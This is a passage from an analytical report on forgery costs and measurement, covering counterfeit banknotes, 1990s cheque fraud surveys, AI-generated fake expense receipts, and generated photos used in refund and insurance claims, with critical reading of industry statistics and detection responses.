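The system's effect is hard to measure. The value of inkjet notes passed in the United States rose from $15.7 million in 2003 to $29.2 million in 2005, so the system did not cause an immediate fall. But many households still owned older equipment, and nobody knows how many more notes people would have printed without the system. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as one layer of protection among several, which seems fair.

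Banknotes suit this kind of control unusually well. Each currency has a few standard designs from a single issuer, a small number of companies make most of the equipment, and honest users rarely need an exact copy of a $20 note. Cheques are harder to protect this way because copiers have no standard pattern to detect. Thousands of banks and businesses issue cheques in their own designs, and many firms have good reason to print their own.

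Differences between countries suggest that access to printers alone did not determine how common counterfeit notes became. Shoppers in Toronto and Chicago could buy much the same printers, but around 2005 about 5 in every million US notes in circulation were counterfeit, compared with 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The US rate is low partly because many of the notes are $1 bills, which few people bother to fake, but even the rate for $100 notes was only about 30 per million. When counterfeit Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11 per cent of merchants stopped accepting the denomination, which protected them but hurt honest customers.

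### Cheques that paid out before anyone knew

A cheque is a written order telling a bank to pay someone. The person who receives it usually deposits it at a different bank, which has to send it to the first bank to collect the money. Americans wrote an estimated 64 billion cheques in 1996, and about 45 billion had to pass between banks. To process so many, banks relied heavily on machines that read a line of account details along the bottom of each cheque.

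The law also limited how long a bank could wait. GAO's *Retail Payments Issues* (1998), a study by the auditors who work for Congress, reports that a 1987 law generally required banks to let customers withdraw the money from a local cheque within two business days. The bank that the cheque was drawn on had until midnight on the day after it received the cheque to reject it, and a rejected cheque then had to travel back, usually on paper. A shopkeeper can inspect a banknote before handing over the goods, but a bank could pay out in good faith on a false cheque and learn that the other bank had rejected it only after the customer had left with the cash. Employers who reimburse staff for receipts have a similar problem.

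In 1996 the Federal Reserve asked Congress to let banks hold local cheques for three days instead of two. American Banker's *Fed Urges an Extra Day For Checks to Be Cleared* reported that Fed staff calculated the extra day would let banks clear more than 80 per cent of local cheques before releasing the money. Consumer groups objected that it would create hardship for people waiting for wages or other deposits, and in 1998 the limit was still two days.

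The cost of forging a cheque had fallen much as the cost of forging a note had. In 1993 Bruce Brett, the head of the American Bankers Association's cheque fraud task force, recalled that a four-colour press had cost $250,000 twenty-five years earlier. By 1994 he estimated that the equipment for professional work cost less than $3,000. Cheques also brought in more per success. The average loss per case in surveys from the 1990s was between about $640 and $1,500, so one success at a bank counter could bring in as much as dozens of forged $20 notes.

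### What the cheque surveys found

The association's surveys found that banks lost $568 million to cheque fraud in 1991 and $815 million in 1993, while the number of cases rose from 537,000 to 1.27 million. The Federal Reserve's 1996 report to Congress, as American Banker summarised it, estimated losses of $615 million on 529,000 cheques in 1995, of which institutions recovered $256 million. Fewer than one cheque in 100,000 was fraudulent. The last column of this table shows losses divided by cases.

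| Year | Survey | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Bankers Association | 537,000 | $568 million | $1,060 |
| 1993 | Bankers Association | 1,270,000 | $815 million | $640 |
| 1995 | Federal Reserve | 529,000 | $615 million | $1,160 |
| 1999 | Bankers Association | about 448,000 | $679 million | about $1,520 |
| 2001 | Bankers Association | 600,085 | $698 million | $1,160 |

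These figures don't form a reliable series. The Federal Reserve surveyed savings institutions and credit unions as well as banks, yet found fewer than half as many cases as the association had two years earlier. Its survey was voluntary, and the two organisations may not have counted the same things. *Amount of Check Fraud Rose Substantially in '93* (1994), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gave the 1991 loss as $247 million. That is exactly the difference between $568 million and $815 million, so the reporter probably mistook the increase for the starting figure.

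The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised them in 1996 to train staff, tighten the rules for opening accounts and cashing cheques, and use paper with security features. Some banks began to send account details electronically ahead of the paper cheques, and by 1997 they handled almost 5 per cent of cheques between banks this way. In GAO's small sample, the three nationwide electronic services hardly raised the share of bad local cheques returned within two days. A programme in rural Michigan did much better, because the cheques stayed at the bank where customers had deposited them. Large banks were reluctant to rely on the electronic data alone, since it could not reveal a forged signature.

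Attempted cheque fraud then rose from $2.2 billion in 1999 to $4.3 billion in 2001, while losses rose by less than 3 per cent, according to Bank Systems & Technology's *Attempted Check Fraud Doubles to $4.3 Billion*. The American Bankers Association credited banks' prevention systems. That is plausible, but banks can count only the failed attempts they notice, so better detection raises the number of recorded attempts as well as lowering losses. Banking Exchange's *Check Fraud on the Rise Despite Anti-Scam Efforts, ABA Says* reported that losses in 2018 were still $1.3 billion, out of $15.1 billion attempted.

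### Substitution or expansion when the counting also changed

For banknotes, the value of counterfeits and the number of offenders support different conclusions. Between 1995 and 2004, the value of inkjet notes passed in the United States rose by about $23 million, while the value of all other false notes fell by roughly $15 million. About two thirds of the increase in inkjet notes, by value, therefore seems to have replaced other counterfeits.

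Most of the people arrested with inkjet notes were probably new to counterfeiting. Inkjet-related arrests rose by 3,308 between 1995 and 2005, while other counterfeiting arrests fell by 1,447. Even if that entire fall came from offenders switching to inkjet printers, they would account for less than half of the increase. The same calculation for counterfeiting plants gives a share of under a fifth.

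The two findings are consistent because the falling and rising totals mostly involved different people. Professional offset notes came largely from abroad, and Colombia was the main foreign supplier. From 2001 American and Colombian police jointly closed printing operations there, and the Treasury reports a measurable fall in Colombian notes. Counterfeiting by people with home printers, such as teenagers in Ohio, grew separately while police put pressure on the Colombian press operators, and the total hid both changes. A fall in the old method that matches a rise in the new is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than it appears, unless the same offenders could plausibly have used both.

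Arrest figures depend on how hard the police look. In the 1990s the Secret Service was expanding its work abroad and the Treasury was introducing new notes, but GAO remarked in 1996 that these efforts were incomplete, so it was too early to judge their success. Congress strengthened the penalties in 2001. Police effort hardly affects the Federal Reserve's own count of counterfeits. Its machines found about 60 false $100 notes per million in 1996 and about 21 in 2004. The rate rose to 44 in 2005, largely because of supernotes deposited from Peru. But shops and banks catch most inkjet notes before they reach the Federal Reserve, so the count is better evidence that professional counterfeiting fell than that amateur counterfeiting stayed small.

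Cheques have no comparable measure. While the Federal Reserve was preparing its survey, Brett predicted an increase, both because fraud was probably worse and because banks were "more attuned to the problem now". The surveys cannot separate these effects. For greater awareness alone to explain the rise, banks in 1991 would have had to miss 58 per cent of the cases they would have counted by the 1993 standard, or 30 per cent by value. Banks are more likely to overlook small losses than large ones, so the rise in value is probably more reliable than the rise in cases. Cheque fraud probably did grow, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

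It is even less clear who the new offenders were. Brett blamed small criminal organisations. His association's task force cited a Justice Department study in which most forgery and fraud offenders were white men under 28. American Banker's *Fed Polls Banks on Check Fraud and a Remedy* reported that the Federal Reserve had planned to ask how much of the fraud was organised, but dropped the question because it could not define the term clearly.

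The published totals also don't show how much of the rise came from desktop publishing and how much from the 1987 law, both of which bankers blamed. The law gave every kind of cheque fraud more time to succeed, including stolen cheques and cheques drawn on closed accounts, whereas a printer helps mainly with counterfeits. If counterfeit cheques had risen much faster than the other kinds, the printer would be the likelier cause, but the headline figures combine them all. When GAO asked five large banks about their worst losses since 1995, they named counterfeit cheques alongside forged signatures and endorsements, which don't require a printer.

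## Fake expense receipts after image generators learned to write legible text

Home printers made it cheap to print a false document, but someone still had to design it. Since the spring of 2025, image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, have been able to do the design too. The effect has been easiest to measure in expense claims, where employees submit receipts to be repaid for work spending.

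### Why image generators used to misspell

Most image generators before 2025 were diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture step by step until it matches the description. They learned from pictures paired with short captions. A caption like "a café in Paris" doesn't include the words on the awning, so the models learned what lettering looks like without learning to write. They also processed the user's request in chunks instead of letter by letter, and many worked on a compressed copy of the picture, which blurred small letters.

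In late March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. The language model now produced the picture itself, so it could use what it had learned about spelling. In August 2025 researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published results on CVTG-2K, a benchmark that requires several separate pieces of text in each picture. FLUX.1 dev, a popular model from 2024, wrote about 50 per cent of the words correctly, OpenAI's model about 86 per cent, and Alibaba's own Qwen-Image, which anyone can download, about 83 per cent.

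Legible text was meant to make image generators useful for menus, posters, invitations, labelled diagrams and advertisements. Its criminal use was obvious almost at once. About a week after the release, an article from the University of Technology Sydney warned that employees and taxpayers could now invent receipts. Posts explaining how to do this soon appeared on social media, recalls Anant Kale, who runs AppZen, a company whose software checks expense claims, in The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story.

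### What a false receipt cost before

Decades ago, a forger needed special paper and a printer to fake a receipt. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, Schneier remembers a British company that advertised fake receipts to people hiding affairs. Once shops printed receipts by computer, forgers needed some artistic skill to make a fake look realistic. Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), says in Accounting Today's *AI forgeries launch new phase in anti-fraud arms race* that most people who thought of padding an expense claim were unwilling to make that effort.

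Some employees faked receipts before image generators could write legible text. Fortune (2018) mentions reports that the bank Wells Fargo had fired or suspended more than a dozen employees for doctoring meal receipts. Websites offered an easier method, with receipt templates that a visitor only had to fill in. NZ Herald described such sites as a problem for finance departments before image generators existed. An AppZen consultant says that people created more than 3.5 million fake receipts on the four largest sites in six months. That figure comes from a sales presentation, and nobody knows how many of the receipts reached an employer, but one in a hundred would be 35,000.

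How much an employee saves by using a chatbot therefore depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who would have spent an evening editing a picture saves the evening, but someone who already used a template site saves a few minutes and perhaps a small fee. For the second employee, the chatbot's main attraction may be that it is already open on the office computer. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, calls the template sites "sketchy", and some people who would never visit one may be more willing to type a request into a program they use every day.

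### What AppZen counted

AppZen reported that image generators made none of the fake receipts it flagged in March 2025. *Expenses fraud* (2025), an article from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, puts the share at about 14 per cent by September. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8 per cent. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that this share represented 1,471 AI-generated receipts, with which 745 employees at 174 companies claimed a total of $148,143.

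One customer, among the ten largest American companies by revenue, accounts for a large part of these totals from *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026). The last three rows of this table come from dividing the published figures.

| | All customers | The Fortune 10 company | All the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 174 | 1 | 173 |
| Employees caught | 745 | 142 | 603 |
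| AI-generated receipts | 1,471 | 340 | 1,131 |
| Amount claimed | $148,143 | $34,953 | $113,190 |
| Receipts per employee | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Amount per employee | $199 | $246 | $188 |
| Amount per company | $851 | $34,953 | $654 |

A typical company in the group caught three or four employees and claims worth a few hundred dollars. These are small sums for the period, which Thrift gives as twelve months and TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* gives as fourteen.

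The average AI-generated receipt was for about $101, compared with $182 for a template fake. The median was only $32, so the smaller half of the receipts totalled at most about $23,600, or 16 per cent of the overall amount. Most of the money came from a minority of larger claims. One telecom employee in Australia claimed $12,900, almost 9 per cent of the worldwide amount, with eleven receipts. An employee of a European optical retailer submitted 45 fakes on 15 expense reports at just under $50 each.

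The 70.8 per cent is a share of the fake receipts that AppZen caught, not of all receipts or all expense fraud. PYMNTS's headline presents it as a share of expense fraud, but plenty of that fraud uses genuine receipts, such as when an employee claims a family dinner as a client meeting. AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fake receipts remain "an extremely small percentage" of those employees submit.

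Zero is a believable figure for March 2025, because OpenAI released its generator only in the last week of that month, but the later growth reflects both more AI-generated fakes and better tools for recognising them. *Fake Receipts 2.0*, from the rival software company SAP Concur, reports that the company's new detector finds about 18 times as many AI-generated receipts as earlier checks, which looked only for known receipt websites. An improvement of that size could account for much of a rising trend.

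SAP Concur flagged about 1 per cent of the receipts it reviewed as possibly AI-generated. When fakes are rare, even a good detector's mistakes can make up a large share of its flags. If the detector wrongly flagged one genuine receipt in 200, about half of the flagged receipts would be genuine.

### What employees say they have done

Survey answers suggest far more faking than AppZen found. Emburse, which also sells expense software, paid a research agency to poll 1,000 American and 1,000 British workers online in May 2026. Its *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the Americans said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of the British workers said they had used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts.

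The American figure has three parts. Nineteen per cent had invented a purchase, 15 per cent had raised the price of a real one, and 6 per cent had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. PYMNTS and Thrift both describe these as shares of the people who admitted faking, but they add up to 40, so they must be shares of the whole American sample. The last group faked a receipt but claimed only money they were owed. Without them, 34 per cent of the Americans admitted cheating.

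The survey's figure is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. If AppZen's 174 companies had only 1,000 employees each, the 745 people it caught would be 0.4 per cent of the staff, about one eightieth of the survey's rate. Fakes that the software missed must explain some of the gap, and not every employee files expenses. But nine per cent of the survey's respondents said they had *built* an AI tool for faking receipts, which is difficult to believe of ordinary office workers. People who answer online polls for a reward sometimes agree to almost anything, which inflates the figures for rare behaviour.

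The poll's margin of error of 3 percentage points covers only random sampling error, not careless answers or a sample that differs from the workforce. The survey may still be a reasonable guide to the order of the three groups, in which more people invent or inflate purchases than replace lost receipts. It is much weaker evidence of how common AI-generated receipts are than its headline suggests.

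In an SAP Concur survey published by Accounting Today, 67 per cent of chief financial officers thought AI-falsified expenses were likely in their organisation, but only one respondent in ten knew of any. IBTimes UK's *AI Tools Fuel Rise in Fake Business Receipts as Companies Lose Millions* cites a survey by Medius, another finance software company, in which nearly 30 per cent of finance staff had noticed more falsified claims since OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, ten months before it could draw a receipt, so some of those staff probably noticed an increase that had another cause.

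### What the fraud examiners' figures add

The ACFE does not sell expense software, so its evidence is a useful comparison. Since the 1990s, it has collected cases of *occupational fraud*, in which people steal from their own employer. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, down from $145,000 in the previous edition, and a typical fraud lasted a year before anyone noticed.

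These cases hardly overlap with AppZen's. The median loss is more than 500 times what the average employee in AppZen's data claimed, and three quarters of the ACFE's cases involved at least $22,000. Examiners rarely investigate small false claims. The cases also end when AppZen's AI share was still around 14 per cent. The fall in the median loss therefore doesn't show whether image generators are harmful, and neither would a rise.

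The ACFE and SAS's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) is based on an October 2025 survey of ACFE members. In it, 55 per cent of respondents expected forgery of documents with generative AI to increase significantly over the next two years, and only 7 per cent considered their organisation more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 77,392 members who received the questionnaire gave usable answers. The survey is also less independent than the case data, because SAS sells anti-fraud software and the respondents' work depends on fraud. Still, the results show that concern extends beyond the companies selling receipt detectors.

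### New offenders or a new method

The share of fake receipts that AppZen attributes to image generators could have risen in very different ways. Suppose that its software flagged 100 fake receipts in a period before the change, all made from templates. The table gives three later situations in which image generators account for 70.8 per cent of the fakes and each type keeps its published average value.

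| | Template fakes | AI-generated fakes | All fakes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | $18,200 |
| Same number of fakes | 29 | 71 | 100 | $12,500 |
| Same amount of money | 43 | 103 | 146 | $18,200 |
| No fall in template fakes | 100 | 242 | 342 | $42,700 |

If the total number of fakes stayed the same, AI-generated receipts only replaced template fakes, and employers lost about a third less money. If template fakes never declined, every AI-generated receipt was additional, and losses more than doubled. AppZen's published figures are consistent with either case. Telling them apart requires the number of template and AI-generated fakes per million receipts checked, before and after March 2025, counted with the same detector. Neither AppZen nor SAP Concur has published those counts.

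SAP Concur's head of product marketing, Chris Juneau, says AI has changed how expense fraud happens but has not made it more frequent. His claim deserves some weight because a company selling fraud detection would gain more by reporting a surge, but he gives no totals to support it.

Emburse's figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. In its 2026 poll, 27 per cent of Americans admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, 3 points more than in its 2024 survey. A different pollster ran the earlier survey on a different sample, and with about 1,000 people in each, a 3-point gap could easily be chance. If image generators had led many more people to cheat, the figure might have risen more. But it measures a related kind of fraud that doesn't require a fake receipt, since an employee can claim a private dinner with the real one.

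The smaller claims look more like expansion. When a fake receipt took an evening to make, only a fairly large claim was worth the effort, but once it takes a minute, a $32 lunch is worth inventing. Verma also describes a change from one fake big enough to justify the risk to many tiny ones. Under the invented figures in the earlier break-even example, a $32 fake would still lose money, so the people submitting them must think their chance of being caught is below about one in 140.

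Verma also says that offenders deliberately keep claims below their employers' automatic approval limits. Some probably do, but $32 is also an ordinary price for a meal or a taxi, and fakes that replace lost receipts would be for ordinary amounts. To show intent, AppZen would have to compare the fakes with genuine receipts from the same companies, or show that the fakes cluster just under each company's limit.

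Automatic approval weakens the case for image generators as a cause of receipt fraud. In Business Travel News' *AI Auditing Fraud Detection Tops Satisfaction Levels*, the travel company Navan says that 73 per cent of the expenses it processes go through without human involvement. If nobody looks at a receipt, a crude fake may do as well as a good one. Many employers also check only a sample: American Banker describes finance teams that review one expense report in ten, and AppZen's webinar uses one in five. At those rates, a perfect forgery can raise the chance of payment by no more than 10 or 20 percentage points, because most claims would have gone through anyway. More realistic images therefore help fraudsters most against employers who examine every receipt by eye, while elsewhere the generator mainly saves them time.

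The number of claims per person is ambiguous too. The average employee caught with AI-generated receipts claimed $199, only slightly more than the amount claimed on a single template fake. People who once submitted one larger receipt may now submit two smaller ones, or the offenders may be newcomers testing what they can get away with. AppZen has not said how many template fakes each offender used to submit.

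CTMfile reports that 41 per cent of the offenders at one Fortune 10 company were repeat offenders. The other 59 per cent were presumably caught only once, but they may have offended before. AppZen says it holds the largest collection of forensically tested receipts, real and fake, so it could probably check how many of the 745 employees had submitted a template fake before 2025. Those who had were substituting generated receipts for template ones. The rest might be new to this kind of fraud, though some may have joined the company too recently to have an earlier record.

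On present evidence, the change of method is well established, and some increase in attempts is likely because small fakes are now worth the effort. Whether many previously honest employees have started cheating is unknown. The claim that AI made cheating possible for them rests mainly on informed opinion, such as Wilder's remark that AI suits "lazier fraudsters". In Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, the accountant Ray Sang says that AI widened the opportunity for people who already had a motive, which fits both new and experienced fraudsters.

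### From the picture to the payment

Employers first tried to detect the AI-generated images. OpenAI told Fox Business, for *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, that its images carry hidden metadata identifying them as AI-generated. The payments company Ramp changed its software to look for such markers. These checks cost little and catch careless offenders, but files can lose their metadata. Wilder adds that anyone can modify some image models, so an agreement among the large companies would not cover them all.

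The accountants disagree about whether people can still spot the fakes. Juneau tells SAP Concur's customers not to trust their eyes. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics at ICAEW, says he has not yet seen an AI-generated receipt that would truly fool him. He may be a careful reader, but he would not have noticed any that did fool him. Wilder distrusts software companies' promises about automatic detection because he thinks the tools for making fakes are improving faster than the tools for catching them.

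He recommends company credit cards and bank records instead. When an employee pays by card, the shop's terminal and the bank record the merchant, date and amount. The employee cannot edit that record, and the employer can check the claim against it, so the quality of a forged receipt no longer matters. Tod McDonald's company, Valid8, already worked from bank statements when the new image generators arrived, and he told Accounting Today that the generators hadn't changed its plans.

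Among Emburse's categories, this check catches invented purchases, which have no matching payment, and inflated ones, which have a payment for a smaller amount. An honest employee who fakes a receipt to replace a lost one still gets reimbursed, because the purchase was genuine and has a matching payment. An image detector would flag all three kinds of receipt, leaving the employer to work out who was cheating. AppZen itself acknowledges in *AI-generated fake receipts* that some employees are only replacing lost receipts.

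The check fails when the payment is real but the purpose is false. If an employee buys a birthday dinner on the company card and claims it as client entertainment, the receipt matches the card record. To catch this, employers need other evidence, such as the employee's diary and travel records, which ICAEW's contributors suggest comparing with claims. Cash purchases leave no card record, and when employees use their own cards, the employer sees the payment only if the employees share their statements.

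Some employers avoid the problem by ending reimbursement. Sofidel, a paper manufacturer with 7,000 employees in 17 countries, gave its staff prepaid cards through Soldo. TechFinitive, which drew on Soldo's material, reports that this eliminated reimbursements. Employees no longer ask for money back, so they cannot use a fake receipt to get cash. Businesses are also testing receipts that the shop sends directly to the employer. The fixed daily allowances that Felson and Clarke recommended largely remove the gain from faking meal receipts, although some employees will spend less than the allowance and keep the rest.

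These measures can also help honest staff. In the Emburse poll, 51 per cent of the Americans who had passed off personal purchases as business expenses said they had paid fees or card interest because of slow repayment. They have a reason to excuse themselves, so the figure does not prove that delay causes fraud. But a company card removes both the delay and the opportunity for fraud, so staff are less likely to resent it than the many security checks that slow honest people down.

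Employers have more time to respond than banks had with forged cheques, because they can compare a claim with the card record before paying. They also know who made the claim and can dismiss that person later. But their incentive to act is modest. Detected AI-generated claims averaged $851 per company, so an expensive new system would be hard to justify on that ground alone. Fewer than 30 per cent of the corporate travel buyers Business Travel News surveyed used AI tools to audit expenses.

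Companies whose staff already pay with company cards can match claims to payments at almost no cost, so they should adopt the check first. Fake receipts should persist longer where staff still use cash or their own cards. If the check spreads, AppZen's next figures should include fewer claims for meals that never happened. More of the remaining fraud should then be private purchases with real payments and genuine receipts.

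## Generated pictures in refund claims, insurance claims and identity checks

An employer can check a meal receipt against a card payment, but no payment record shows whether a toy arrived torn or a car door is dented, so shops and insurers often rely on a photograph from the person asking for money. Banks similarly rely on a picture of a passport when they open an account for a stranger. According to Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing from an American law firm, companies now conduct many important transactions using images of objects, and models such as Google's Gemini 3 can fabricate those images.

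### Why shops pay on the strength of a photograph

Taking back a damaged item often costs a shop more than the item is worth. Practical Ecommerce, a trade site for online sellers, explains that sellers of cheap or perishable goods may therefore refund customers after seeing a photo and let them keep the goods.

Whether that is sensible depends on how many claims are false. Let s be the cost of shipping and inspecting one return, R the refund, and q the share of claims that are false. If honest customers send their goods back and dishonest ones give up, demanding returns saves the shop money when

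q > s / (R + s)

Herley's scammer faced the same kind of condition when deciding whether to answer every email. If a return costs $15, demanding back a $30 box of fruit saves money only if more than a third of claims are false. For a $489 duvet set, the threshold is about 3 per cent. This calculation leaves out the annoyance to honest customers, which gives shops another reason to trust the photograph.

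Chinese platforms took this trust further than most. In 2021 the discount shopping platform Pinduoduo began to offer refunds without returns on perishable goods. By 2023 the policy covered every kind of product and was normal across the industry, according to TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash and regulatory pressure* (2025). Platforms could grant these refunds without asking the merchant, who lost both the money and the goods. Caixin Global's *E-commerce platforms' buyer-friendly policies leave door open for scammers* (December 2024) described widespread scams that exploited the policy. Fan's *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (April 2025) reported that Taobao, Pinduoduo and JD would scrap it and leave refund requests to merchants.

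Claims with doctored pictures became news that autumn. China Daily (2025) describes a fruit seller in Jiaxing who films every parcel before shipping it. Over three months, several buyers sent him pictures of rotten or infested fruit, and his daughter noticed what looked like the trace of a watermark on one of them. The platform rejected her complaint for lack of evidence, and its staff said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. The orders came to less than 1,000 yuan ($142), too little to open a fraud case. In Guangxi, a platform sided with a buyer who wanted a refund on a 50-yuan plush toy, and reversed its decision only after the shop owner's post about it attracted wide attention.

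One buyer claimed that six of the eight crabs in a box had arrived dead, and received 195 yuan. The seller, surnamed Gao, then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs did not match across the buyer's photos and videos. The police found that the buyer had faked the video with AI, recovered the money and detained the buyer for eight days.

These refunds were worth about $7 and $28, so small refund claims are a likely place for this fraud to grow, as $32 receipts are in expense fraud.

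The platforms also had little reason to check carefully, because the merchants bore the losses. Merchants now handled refund requests, but the platforms still ruled on disputes. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor quoted by China Daily, says platforms have no duty to verify customers' evidence thoroughly, though he thinks they should warn merchants about pictures that show clear signs of AI. A company that bears the loss itself has more reason to check. When a customer claimed that a pair of trainers worth more than $600 had arrived scuffed and stained, Order Protection, an American parcel insurer, asked for a video. The customer replied that they had thrown the shoes away because there was glass in the box.

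Chinese sellers have less success when they ask buyers for a video or a picture from another angle. One complains in Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* that buyers refuse. A refusal is informative, but it helps the seller only if the platform treats it as a reason to withhold the refund. The Chinese authorities have since launched tools to detect generated refund pictures, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

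### Many reports and few counts

Reports of the same trick have come from several countries. Lu, in *China consumers use AI to alter product photos*, described shop owners who received generated pictures of damaged goods around the Double 11 sales in November 2025. Two months earlier, Scott (2025), in *AI reviews are the latest threat to online sellers*, reported warnings from Airbnb hosts and sellers on the second-hand clothing site Vinted. OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) adds Amazon and the French retailer Fnac, and Clark (2026), in *AI Food Fraud*, describes British restaurants whose customers used generated pictures to get refunds and free meals.

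The few available counts are low. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) reports that Scott Tannen, who runs the bedding company Boll & Branch, became suspicious of a photo of torn sheets because cotton does not fray that way. A search of recent customer complaints turned up only a handful of other pictures that looked generated. Bogg, which makes beach bags, sees a couple of cases a month. Zhao also described this kind of fraud as rare at the end of 2025.

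Companies that sell fraud protection describe a larger problem. Jordan Shamir says his company, Yofi, used to see isolated cases and now sees them daily, though Yofi works with thousands of brands, so each could still have very few. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports that Forter, another such company, calls generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but a form of abuse that starts near zero can grow fastest and still be small. In the same data, 53 per cent of merchants had trouble with customers who wear clothes and then return them, which requires no picture.

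American retailers and the returns company Happy Returns estimate that about 14 per cent of all returns are fraudulent and cost over $100 billion a year. The use of generated pictures could increase many times without noticeably changing a total that large. Modern Retail's experts say generated pictures are still not the most popular technique.

Low counts could also mean that shops miss the good fakes. Tannen conceded that some had probably got through. The pictures sellers describe have watermarks, impossible tears, or dry boxes around a supposed spill, so they are evidence about careless offenders.

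Ordinary shoppers make some of these claims and organised groups make others. Forter describes "returns-as-a-service", in which a group obtains the refund for a shopper and keeps a percentage. Sucharita Kodali, a retail analyst at the research firm Forrester, says a small share of fraudsters are behind a huge majority of false return claims. If she is right, a shared list of repeat claimants would prevent more fraud than an image detector. Before image generators existed, claimants submitted genuine photos copied from review sites or photos altered in Photoshop. Nobody has counted how many of the people now sending generated pictures previously used those methods.

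Retailers have mostly responded by asking for a second piece of evidence. Boll & Branch used to send a replacement as soon as a customer supplied a photo. When it asked the customer with the torn sheets for a video call, the customer never answered, and most of the other suspicious claims the company received stalled the same way. It now plans to check each customer's purchase and return history, and may inspect goods at its warehouse before paying.

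Bogg doesn't always ask customers to return defective bags, because the bags are bulky, but it now does when a claim looks suspicious. A much larger share of suspicious claims are false than of claims in general, so returns that would be wasteful to require for every claim can be worthwhile for these. The rule depends on staff recognising which claims are suspicious. Maggie Kwasnica, who manages customer experience at Bogg, also worries that honest customers will have to take extra steps.

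Product recalls may have the same problem, since companies usually want to make claiming easy. Foley's *When Recalls Go Rogue*, from another American law firm, reports that in April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for evidence about recall fraud and mentioned AI-generated submissions.

### Altered pictures in insurance claims

Insurers lose far more on each successful fraud than shops do. British insurers detected 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, according to the Association of British Insurers' *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion*. The average claim was about £11,800, down from about £12,900 a year earlier, because the number of claims rose by 12 per cent and their total value by only 2 per cent. Detected frauds were therefore getting smaller before the better image generators of 2025 arrived.

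The large insurers' figures for 2025 are higher, but none of them isolates the effect of AI. Aviva (2026) announced a record 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million. The record partly reflects Aviva's purchase of Direct Line in July 2025, since the total included Direct Line for the first time. Excluding Direct Line, the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39 per cent and that of liability fraud by 32 per cent.

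Aviva says fraudsters increasingly use AI to fabricate accident scenes and damage, but it does not say how many claims involve this. It attributes the rising values to a shift from staged collisions to exaggerated claims for repairs, hire cars and injuries. It attributes the liability increase to inflated claims for lost earnings, rehabilitation costs and injuries, which a generated picture of a damaged car would do little to support.

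Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* reports that the insurer detected £86.8 million in fraudulent claims in 2025, 71 per cent more than the year before, and attributes some of the rise to better detection. It lists five recent examples of altered or borrowed pictures. In one, an AI filter made a designer watch look damaged. In two others, the claimant added damage in Photoshop. The fourth used pictures of broken luggage from the internet, and in the fifth someone changed a car's number plate to claim for the same damage twice. Many of the altered pictures Admiral receives are amateurish. These examples suggest that AI is being used alongside older methods and has not yet replaced them.

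Admiral's survey gives a rough idea of how many more people might inflate a claim if it were easier. In it, 13 per cent of people admitted to inflating a claim, and 25 per cent had been tempted to. If the second group includes the first, about 12 per cent were tempted but didn't do it, nearly as many as did. Only some of them would have done it if altering a photo were easier, since people can also inflate a claim by overstating a price.

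In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), commissioned by a company that sells fraud detection, 36 per cent of 1,000 American adults said they were at least somewhat likely to help a claim along with a "small edit", even against the insurer's rules. The share was 55 per cent in Generation Z, the youngest adults, and 12 per cent among baby boomers. But a "small edit" can be innocent, and 52 per cent thought it acceptable to brighten a photo so that damage was easier to see. The 13 per cent who accepted creating a picture of damage that never happened are more telling, though they risked nothing by saying so in a survey, and a claimant who did it would risk losing the whole claim.

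The same people were poor judges of how common the practice is. Twenty-nine per cent believed that people use AI to manipulate insurance claims more than half the time. Verisk also surveyed 300 insurance managers, and 99 per cent had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents, but a manager who had seen one in an entire career counts the same as one who sees one a day.

Insurers changed how they handle claims, much as employers first did in response to fake receipts. Over the previous year, 54 per cent had increased training and 51 per cent had written new guidance for staff who meet suspicious pictures. About two thirds used detection software from an outside supplier. While 58 per cent felt very confident of spotting edits to a real photo, only 32 per cent felt that way about wholly synthetic images. Thirty-eight per cent complained that the tools missed too many frauds, and 35 per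 cent that they flagged too many honest claims.

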